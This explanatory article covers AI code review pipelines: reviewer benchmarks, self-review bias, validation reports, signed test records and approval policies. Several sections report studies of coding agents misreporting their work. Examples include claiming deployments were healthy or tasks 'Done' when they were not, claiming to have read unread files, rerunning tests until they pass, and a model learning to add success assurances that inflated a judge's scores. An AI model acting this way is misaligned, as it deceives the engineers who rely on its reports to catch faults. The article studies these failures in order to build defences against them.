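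Attempts to refute findings can cause reviewers to miss real problems. For example, one agent might object that the payment retry charges twice if a reply gets lost. A verifying agent that can't see how the payment service handles repeated charges may drop the objection as unproven. In AACR-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more precise when it worked as an agent, but it found far fewer problems.

Another way to measure usefulness is to check whether anyone edits the code after a comment. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 22,000 comments from 178 repositories, written by 16 review tools that run as GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automatic tasks. Two language models then examined 4,486 of the AI comments and 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods. One judged whether a comment made a specific suggestion, and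 the other judged whether later edits carried it out.

Depending on the tool, between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments led to a change, compared with 60% of the human comments. Tools that commented on a particular block of lines prompted changes more often than those that discussed a whole file. About 40% of the comments from the most popular tool contained no specific suggestion. Short comments with a code example led to changes more often.

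Most of these tools sent a model little more than the diff, and many used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the low rates are weak evidence about current agents. The rates are also an imperfect measure of suggestion quality, because a developer may decline a correct suggestion or follow a poor one to end the discussion.

More comments don't necessarily make human reviewers better at finding serious faults. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of severe ones, and didn't save them time.

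### Benchmarks of what reviewers find

Researchers need changes with known faults to measure how many a reviewer misses. Recall is the share of those faults that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two, in which cautious agents miss serious faults and thorough agents make them hard to find among comments that developers can't use.

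Benchmarks differ in what they count as a known fault. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses the issues that human reviewers raised. Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent together identified about 40% of them. This standard is imperfect because an agent gets no credit for finding a real fault that the reviewers missed. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 584 bugs from SWE-bench, traced back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best of eight review agents found about a third of these bugs, and Google's commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

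Yang and colleagues used bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, half of them before the merge and half afterwards. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories. An agent gets the old pull request and a copy of the repository in which it can search and run code, but isn't told that there is a bug. Three judge models then vote on whether any of its comments describes the known bug. Claude Opus 5, the best model, produced these results:

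| Comments counted, in the agent's own order | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| First three | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

A review cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. The right-hand column is more relevant to a pipeline because it covers bugs that human reviewers had let through. Claude Opus 5 missed about a third of them even when its first ten comments were counted. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision. The agent wrote about six comments per review, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match the known bug were correct.

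Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, which accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The rest may be because the models lack specialised knowledge. A company should therefore expect models to score lower on its own code than on a public benchmark. Yang and colleagues recommend building a private benchmark from past bugs.

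When agents missed a bug, they had usually read the faulty code but not understood it. Across runs of six leading models, the agent opened the faulty file in 95.6% of cases, commented on it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. Agents spent only 8% of their turns running code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

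The odds of finding a bug were also about half as high in pull requests that fixed another bug, perhaps because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works. They were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the diff. The bug in the payment retry is harder to find for both reasons, since the change looks like a fix for failed purchases and the bug depends partly on another service.

Reviewing a change over several rounds is also difficult. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested existing review tools on discussions in which the code changes between comments and found consistently low recall.

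### One model as writer and reviewer

Several effects can make a model a poor judge of its own work, and they have different remedies. For example, a model that doesn't know a payment can succeed without a reply may write a faulty retry and then approve it.

The easiest bias to avoid arises when a model judges code in the same conversation in which it wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When rating patches in a new conversation, the models scored the correct patch above the incorrect one in 99% of pairs. When they rated a patch straight after writing it, this fell to between 89% and 92%, mainly because they overrated incorrect patches. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Reviewing code in a fresh context, as Anthropic's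 Claude Code team already does, avoids much of this bias.

Models can also prefer code that looks like their own. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. The difference disappeared after the researchers normalised the code's style. A pipeline could also normalise style before asking a model to choose between two patches.

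A fresh context and uniform style don't help if the reviewer shares the writer's mistaken belief. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also give higher scores to models whose answers resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

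Shared errors make a panel of judges less useful than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × r)
```

Nine judges with a measured correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others. These questions were about language, so the correlation may differ for code. But agents that vote on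 each other's findings and all run the same model probably share even more errors.

Models can recognise some of the mistakes they make when writing code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a formal method had proved vulnerable, and identified 70 as vulnerable. However, every sample was vulnerable and the prompt asked about security, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

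### Does a different reviewer help?

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the solution, couldn't run it, and returned a final version. The table shows how many solutions passed the hidden tests, and how many the reviewer repaired or broke:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
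|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 repaired, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 repaired, 6 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 repaired, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 repaired, 13 broken) |

Review by the other model improved GPT-5.5's solutions but made Claude's worse. The simplest explanation is that Claude was the stronger model on these problems. GPT-5.5 also improved its own solutions considerably when it reviewed them, so a second look is useful even without a second model. At least one of Claude's 26 repairs only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading the program. In a pipeline, a reviewer that can comment but not edit would avoid the 13 broken solutions, although the writer might still follow bad advice.

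In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how many of 150 planted errors reviewers found in 30 Korean-language documents and code modules that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

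In Song's other results, single reviews missed most of the errors planted in the code modules. A fresh review by Claude had a precision of 46.9% and a recall of 36.7%, and GPT-5.4 had 35.6% and 40.0%. A program matched the comments to the planted errors and counted any other real defect as a false alarm, which lowers the precision. Song couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the original output. The 56.7% comes from one of the better combinations of runs.

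CRBugBench gives a more direct comparison on real pull requests. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in its first five comments. Merging three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, and merging reviews from three different models gave 59.8%, at about three and a half times the cost of one review. Asking a single agent for a more comprehensive list worked about as well as either kind of merging and cost roughly the same as an ordinary review. That instruction made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5, so a team has to retest such changes with each new model.

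These experiments support choosing the strongest reviewer available and giving it a fresh context. The benefit of using a reviewer from a different model family than the one that wrote the code is less certain, and is likely to be largest when the reviewer is at least as capable as the model that wrote the code.

### A developer's record of 51 second reviews

A second model may be more useful in everyday reviews than the experiments suggest. In a log from 20 September to 27 October 2026, paddo counted 51 reviews by Codex, Grok or Gemini of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

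One of the serious bugs, similar to the payment retry, made the program count a refund twice after a timeout at Stripe, the payment company. Claude approved the change, but Codex and Grok each found the bug independently.

This is one person's record, and paddo presents it as a signal rather than a benchmark. The 29 reviews cover only about ten changes, and 12 of those reviews were of a single large pull request. Claude ran at medium effort, and some of the code changed between the two reviews, so Claude may not have seen every bug. The record also lacks a comparison with a second Claude review, which might have found some of the same faults. Claude decided which findings were valid, so a blind spot could have affected that count too.

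A second review can be fairly cheap. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes a system at Assembled, a maker of customer-support software, in which Codex and Claude Code review each change separately and a third agent applies the company's approval policy to the results. An attempt costs about $3.57, and the median review takes eight minutes. The company found that two reviewers catch bugs better than one, but gives no detection rates.

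### Turning an objection into a test

The pipeline doesn't need a vote among judge models on the payment retry if it can test the objection. An agent can test "If the payment service charges the card but its reply is lost, checkout charges the card again" against the simulated payment service, because the objection names a condition and a result. A vaguer objection, such as "This retry looks risky", gives an engineer little to check.

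The same run can also show that an objection is wrong. If a judge model flags the corrected retry as also charging twice, the pipeline detects a single charge and drops the objection.

The pipeline should keep objections it can't test and label them as unconfirmed. Other objections require a person to decide something, such as what customers should see when a payment has succeeded but every reply was lost.

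## The report that accompanies a change

By this stage the pipeline has collected the issue behind the payment retry, an old incident report, test results on two versions, staging logs and a judge model's objection. An engineer with forty other pull requests waiting won't read all of this, so the validation report condenses it into one document.

The coding agent already writes a description for the pull request. If agents described their work accurately, a team could do without a separate report.

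### How accurately agents describe their work

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 agent-written pull requests. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

```
score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The three parts measure whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the change touches the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. Only 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below 0.61, the threshold that agreed best with human labels. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Researchers also read 432 descriptions that matched their code only partly or not at all. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming work that was missing from the diff.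 Another 22.0% left out significant changes.

The score is crude: on 600 pull requests that people had labelled, it found just over half of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the low-scoring pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, but misleading text may not be the main reason for the difference. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for markers such as "WIP" (work in progress), so some of the low-scoring ones were probably unfinished drafts.

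Two other studies found that agents' descriptions are usually close to their code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports consistently high similarity in meaning between descriptions and code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) measured how closely a pull request's description matches its commits. The average was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people.

A description can match its diff and still be wrong about the result. The retry's description is accurate about the code, and fewer purchases will probably fail, but some customers will pay twice.

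In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared what agents told developers about their work with the records of that work. Of the 435 messages they examined, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. The logs came from public repositories whose developers had chosen to share them, so the rate may differ inside companies.

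Many of the false claims came with real evidence. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. Another merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.

Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, including deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw no part of at least one file it should have reviewed. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed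 58.2% of the planted faults, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. The tasks required unusually thorough reading, so these rates are probably higher than for simpler work.

Agents are usually right when they admit that work is unfinished. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Although the numbers are small, they suggest that a pipeline can copy an agent's "I did not test this" into the validation report but should check "this works" against the records.

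### What the report should contain

| Part | Contents | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The issue's own words, with a link | A summary by the agent would repeat any misreading |
| Claimed behaviour | Each thing the change should do, in a separate sentence | A reader can check "tries once more after a timeout" but not "improves reliability" |
| Evidence for each claim | The check, its result and a link to the full output | A real result may support a different claim |
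| Versions and environment | Exact base and head versions, settings, and which neighbouring services were real or simulated | A result applies only to what the pipeline tested |
| Failed attempts | Earlier failures, and what changed before the check passed | The test may be flaky, or the agent may have weakened it |
| Not tested | Conditions that no check covered | A reader may take silence for success |
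| Risk | Who could suffer, how badly, and how soon anyone would notice | A rare fault can still be expensive |
| Undo | The steps, the time they take and any damage that remains | Restoring the old code doesn't return a customer's money |

A table is a good format for the claims and their evidence because readers could easily miss an unsupported claim in a paragraph of prose. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a table for checking scientific papers, with columns for the claim, the evidence, a caveat and a status. In its example, the claim that a method works in real 5G networks has the status "unsupported" because the reviewers found no scripts or data from such a network.

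Each claim in the report should be no broader than its evidence. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds in that test, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried it, the real program hung. The agent should have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with the stand-in and that it still had to be tested in the real program.

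The evidence also has to be reproducible. If the report gives the exact version, command, settings and test data, a reader who doubts that "all tests pass" can run the check instead of having to ask the agent again, and so can an engineer investigating an incident six months later. Some staging results can't be repeated exactly because they depend on other services that keep changing. For those, the pipeline should keep the raw logs and state how many times it ran the check. It should also include the measured values, because a screenshot can show a blank page, as Abnormal AI found.

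The number of runs matters because an agent can repeat a check until it passes. A test that passes half the time at random has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing at least once in three runs. If the report includes only the last run, the reader can't distinguish this test from a reliable one.

The "not tested" part is the hardest to write because the list of untested things is endless. A pipeline can start with four sources: open items in the test plan, changed lines that no test ran, failures described in past incident reports, and objections that the judge model raised but couldn't test. For the retry, patch coverage is 100%, so there are no unrun lines to list. The lost reply would come from the incident report or the judge model's objections.

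An agent can also avoid false claims in its report by claiming almost nothing. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage this. They suggest comparing an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report on the same work, and giving the accurate one the best score.

### Records made by the pipeline

The simplest way to prevent an agent from misreporting a test is for another program to run the test and record the result. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that does this. For each check, the tool stores the command, the exit code (a number that shows whether a program succeeded), the number of tests that ran and a hash of the output. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the output, and it changes if the output changes. Failed runs stay in the record. The tool signs each entry, and in the recommended set-up the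 agent never sees the signing key.

Records of this kind would have exposed one of the false reports in AgentSWE. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A pipeline that checked for a test result for that exact file would have found none.

A true result can also go out of date before the merge if another change affects the code that the tests covered. Assay therefore ties each result to the tested module and to everything that module imports, directly or indirectly:

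```
cone hash(m) = hash(contents of m, cone hashes of the modules m imports)
```

Suppose checkout's order module imports a price module. An edit to the price module changes the cone hashes of both, so the order module's test results become stale. An edit to an unrelated search module leaves those results valid. Tiwari and colleagues tried tying results to cone hashes on five public repositories. After a change, 7.9% to 81.9% of results needed a new run, depending on the repository. Tying results to the whole repository would have required repeating all of them. Tying each result only to its own module would have missed 23% to 68% of the results that needed repeating.

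This method misses part of what the payment retry depends on, because it follows imports only within one repository and checkout calls the payment service over a network. If the payment team changes how its service handles repeated charges, checkout's hashes stay the same and its old test results still look valid. The report should therefore list the payment service's version separately.

Someone still has to turn the records into readable sentences, and a language model can do that if each sentence links to a record. *LEDGER* (2026), a tool for auditing agents, shows readers which events it captured and which connections between them it inferred. It also marks where the record is incomplete.

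A second model can then compare the summary with the records. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model had only a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so a reader should open the records behind any claim that the decision depends on.

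### Signed test records

Companies that ship software to others have a similar problem, since their customers can't watch the tests run. in-toto, an open-source project, defines a common format for signed statements about software, called attestations. As Clausner (2024) explains, an attestation has a subject, which identifies the software, and a predicate, which holds information about it. in-toto's format for test results has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link, and the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. A simplified record for the retry might look like this:

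```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "checkout",
               "digest": {"gitCommit": "7d41c0b..."}}],
  "predicateType": "test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [{"name": "checkout-tests.yml"}],
    "passedTests": ["test_retry_after_timeout", "..."],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The long number after `gitCommit` identifies one exact version of the code. If the agent edits a single character and commits the result, the new version has a different number and the record does not apply to it.

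The build system can create these records itself. Gradle, which makes build tools, offers a product that assembles attestations from data its system collects during the build, so nobody has to fill in the results by hand.

A reader who doesn't want every test record can use a summary. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security levels for how software is built. Its *verification summary* is an attestation that someone has checked a piece of software, and it includes the level the software reached and details of the check. A customer can rely on it without seeing the underlying records, so the producer can keep its build process confidential. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* adds another use, avoiding the need to repeat a resource-intensive check. A summary is less useful to a colleague reviewing the retry, because they need to open the test and see how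 its fake payment service fails.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this text about this exact version and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tests were any good. Every line in the record above is true and the signature would be valid, yet the change charges some customers twice. A report from a staging run connected to the wrong database would also get a valid signature. And if the agent can read the key, it can sign any text.

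Signatures on individual records also can't show that someone has left a record out. An agent that chooses which results to submit could run a test five times and submit only the one that passed. To prevent this, the pipeline has to write every run to a log that the agent can't delete entries from.

### Meta's repair agent

Meta has published figures for a system that attached evidence to each of its agent's changes. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, describe how it worked:

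1. When a test failed in merged code, a rule-based program filed a task and tried to find the change that had broken the test.
2. An agent based on Llama, Meta's own language model, read the code, edited it and ran the tests, over several rounds if necessary.
3. The finished patch had to pass three checks. The broken test had to pass, a judge model had to find the patch acceptable, and CI had to succeed.
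4. The system then sent the patch to the team that owned the test. The team also received the test and CI results, the original task and a link to the agent's trajectory.

| February to April 2025 | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for review | 1,589 | 100% |
| Reviewed by an engineer | 1,285 | 81% |
| Merged | 405 | 25.5% of those sent, 31.5% of those reviewed |

All of these patches had passed the three checks, but engineers merged fewer than a third of those they reviewed. Many of the others went unmerged for reasons that had little to do with the code. Of 100 comments that Maddila and colleagues analysed, 47 concerned tests that were flaky or that someone had already fixed. Meta then had the system confirm that a test failed reliably before the agent started work. A validation report can include this confirmation, with the time and version, so the reviewer doesn't have to check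 whether the problem still exists.

Another 11 comments pointed out that the agent didn't understand the production environment. One patch would have removed a flag that was in use. Meta's reviewers couldn't learn this from the test results or the trajectory if the agent had never looked it up, so they needed the operational context as well.

The judge's approval added little information. Engineers had labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found 187 unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of those 187 and 11 of the 57 acceptable ones. Of the 161 patches it approved, 46 (29%) were acceptable, compared with 23% of all 244. Current judges are better, but a report should still give a judge's error rates next to its verdict, because readers may otherwise mistake the verdict for a test result.

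Some reviewers didn't know the code and asked colleagues to take over. Others disputed the evidence. One engineer complained that an unrelated change had broken a tool's tests, "which it claims were rerun to confirm everything passed". Meta rewrote the titles and descriptions to make the agent's reasoning easier to follow. Maddila and colleagues didn't compare patches with and without the attached evidence, so their figures can't show how much the evidence helped.

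### Do explanations help reviewers?

Reviewers want changes explained, particularly when an agent wrote them. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents were less willing to accept an agent's change than a person's without further explanation, even after CI had passed. This held for all eight types of change. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the agent's change lower and 21 rated it higher.

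Explanations also affect which change people choose. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four security flaws. Besides correctness, participants favoured patches that clearly explained the fix, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the patches. Some switched to the supposedly human patch, but most ignored the information.

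None of this shows that explanations help people find faults. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw short functions with a generated assertion (a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result) and judged whether the assertion was right. Some assertions came with a written explanation, which could be exact, incomplete, too strict or wrong.

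The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones made no significant difference. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete explanations and 62.7% with none. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. Yet average confidence was higher with incomplete explanations (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99).

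The description of the retry is incomplete in the same way. It explains what happens when the second attempt succeeds but omits the case where the first attempt also succeeded. The experiment used small textbook functions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for pull requests.

Ten other programmers did similar tasks while thinking aloud. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample. A report can supply such an example. For instance, "If the reply is lost, a customer who bought shoes for 40 euros pays 80" is easier to check than a paragraph on the design of the retry.

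In another experiment, more explanation increased trust but not always agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real pull requests with a model's recommendation to accept or reject them. Participants trusted the model most when it gave review comments and also explained them beside the code. They agreed with it most, 89.22% of the time, when they saw only the comments. Trust and agreement were both lowest when the model gave only a recommendation. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may prompt people to question the model, but the experiment didn't test whether participants caught its wrong recommendations.

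Extra material also takes time to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a controlled trial at Meta of a tool that writes patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking them. Meta then put the patches behind a link that reviewers could open. A validation report can likewise link to logs and trajectories and keep the first page for the claims, the gaps and the risk.

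Asking a model reviewer for explanations has little effect on its verdicts. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models accepted 1.0% of faulty programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. But when models correctly rejected a program, their explanations nearly always identified the fault, according to other models that assessed the explanations. A developer can check such an explanation and run the proposed fix against the tests.

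A description of a change can sway a judge model, just as it can sway a person. Yang and colleagues cite research in which judges relied on confident closing statements. They also cite a case in which a model trained to predict the output of an agent's tools learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate. A pipeline can reduce this risk by giving the judge the request, the diff and the recorded results, but not the agent's own account.

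### The older practice of change requests

Large companies required such documents long before coding agents existed. An engineer who wanted to change a production system filled in a change request, which typically gave the purpose, risk, test results, date and rollback plan. A change advisory board of managers and specialists from outside the team then approved or rejected it. The headings were nearly the same as those of a validation report, but engineers wrote the answers themselves, and few board members knew the code.

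DORA, a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software, reports in *streamlining change approval* that approval by outsiders slowed delivery. The researchers found no evidence that it lowered the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. They did find support for the idea that slow approval leads teams to release larger, riskier batches less often. *Accelerate*, a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim based on the programme's earlier work, calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

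These are correlations, and a company with fragile systems may have set up a board because its changes kept failing. But the case for such boards is weak, because they seem to reject very little. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) summarises a study by the UK's financial regulator of about a million production changes. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms rejected none in 2019. The high approval rate could also mean engineers submit only well-prepared changes, but a board that never rejects anything gives them little reason to prepare.

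The DORA research programme recommends review by a colleague, recorded in the development platform, together with automated tests and monitoring. This also satisfies the common legal requirement that nobody approve their own change. Regulators still expect a formal record. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, published by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, concerns an unrelated European law with the same abbreviation. It describes a structured workflow in which firms register, validate and assess changes. For major changes, the regulator wants the people who approve a change to be separate from those who carry it out. A pipeline's report can supply most of that record without anyone filling in a form.

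### A sample report for the payment retry

Suppose the shop has CI and a staging environment but hasn't yet built a simulated payment service. Its report on the retry might look like this, with invented details:

**Validation report: retry a payment once after a timeout**

| | |
|---|---|
| **Request** | Issue 2841: "Try the payment once more after a timeout before showing the error." |
| **Versions** | Checkout: base `a91f3e2`, head `7d41c0b`. Payment service: 5.12, using the provider's test account. |
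| **Failed attempts** | The agent's first test failed on both versions because of a wrong import. The agent corrected the import. |

| Claim | Evidence | Caveat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout tries again after a timeout | `test_retry_after_timeout` failed on base and passed on head, in 20 of 20 runs each | The fake payment service charges nothing on the first call | Supported for lost requests |
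| Ordinary purchases work as before | All 312 older tests pass; 1,000 staging purchases on each version produced 1,000 charges | No payment call timed out in staging | Supported when no timeout occurs |
| A customer pays at most once per order | None after a timeout | The second call has no idempotency key | **Unsupported** |

| | |
|---|---|
| **Not tested** | **A charge that succeeds but whose reply is lost.** Yesterday's logs contain 10 such charges among 50 timeouts. Also not tested: a slow payment service, and the mobile app's own retries. |
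| **Open objection** | Judge model: "If the reply is lost, checkout charges the card again." Unconfirmed. |
| **Risk** | Customers could pay twice, about 10 a day at the usual rate and more when the payment service is slow. Sales graphs would not show it. A similar fault led to several hundred refunds two years ago. |
| **Undo** | Revert the change and redeploy checkout; there is no flag. Customers already charged twice would still need refunds. |
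| **Records** | Signed test results, staging logs, the agent's trajectory, and the commands to repeat each check. |

The agent's description and the green mark from CI are accurate, but neither covers the third claim. The pipeline added that claim because the incident report was about double charges, and then found no test that supported it. The report omits the 100% patch coverage, which isn't evidence for any of the three claims.

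The agent can also use the "not tested" line to decide what to do next. It can add the lost-reply test, which fails on the head version, and the next report can then list the double charge as a confirmed fault.

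## Deciding which changes may merge

The payment retry change goes back to the agent because a claim about customers' money in its report has no evidence behind it. Most reports are less clear-cut, so a busy team decides in advance which checks and approvals each risk tier needs.

A tier should reflect both how likely a change is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. A long rewrite of an internal statistics page may well contain mistakes, but they would harm few people. The retry adds only four executable lines, but a mistake in them takes money from customers.

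Developers already accept some kinds of change more readily than others. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 73.6% of respondents would accept an agent's cleanup without further explanation once CI had passed, and 66.9% would accept its documentation changes. The share fell to 11.3% for concurrency (code that does several things at once) and 5.4% for authentication and security. The kind of change mattered far more than who wrote it, since the shares for the same two kinds of change written by people were almost as low, at 12.1% and 8.4%.

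### Nobody, one person or two

The Claude Code team uses a classifier to determine whether each change needs approval from nobody, one person or two people. Changes to some paths always need a person's approval, regardless of the classifier's result. paddo lists billing, CI files and the auto-updater, which installs new versions on users' machines, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Protecting CI files and the auto-updater makes sense because an edit to a CI file could switch off a check for every later change, and a faulty updater could stop the team from delivering a fix.

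The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Wang says the team measures progress by the number of human approvals and comments, and by how long a pull request waits for a person. It also tracks the rates of reverts and incidents, because a rise would mean that the time saved on review was being spent on repairs instead.

Other parts of Anthropic are stricter. Clinton mentions entire codebases where people must approve every change. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* still calls for human experts for legal risk, security-sensitive code and trust boundaries (the points where a system accepts data or requests from a less trusted source).

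Companies have only recently begun selling tools that let a model approve code changes. When Anthropic launched its review tool, it described approving pull requests as "still a human call". *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot could approve them by September 2026. On 23 November Anthropic released Claude Ship, a group of agents that review, repair and approve pull requests. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the machine-learning library PyTorch now has an AI reviewer that can approve changes made by the library's own maintainers.

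### The policy file in Claude Approvals

Claude Approvals is the part of Claude Ship that decides who still has to approve a change. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that a team writes its rules in a file in the repository. Each rule names some paths, the number of people required (called seats) and whether Claude may approve. A policy for the shop might start like this:

```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
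version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Help pages: the author is enough, and Claude may approve."
    paths: ["help/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "Checkout takes money: two people, and Claude doesn't approve."
    paths: ["checkout/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

If a pull request changes files in both folders, the stricter rule applies, so nobody can avoid it by combining a payment change with a text correction. Approvals reads the policy from the main code, so editing the policy in a pull request doesn't loosen the rules for that pull request.

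A rule can also have a condition. Some conditions use facts about the pull request, such as its author or the number of changed lines. Others use a classifier's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. Conditions can't use CI results, so a team has to keep CI as a separate requirement in GitHub.

*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of a routine change, a correction to misleading documentation. An agent opened the pull request, the review tool found no blocking issues, and a documentation reviewer signed off. The change passed Claude Approvals and merged the same evening.

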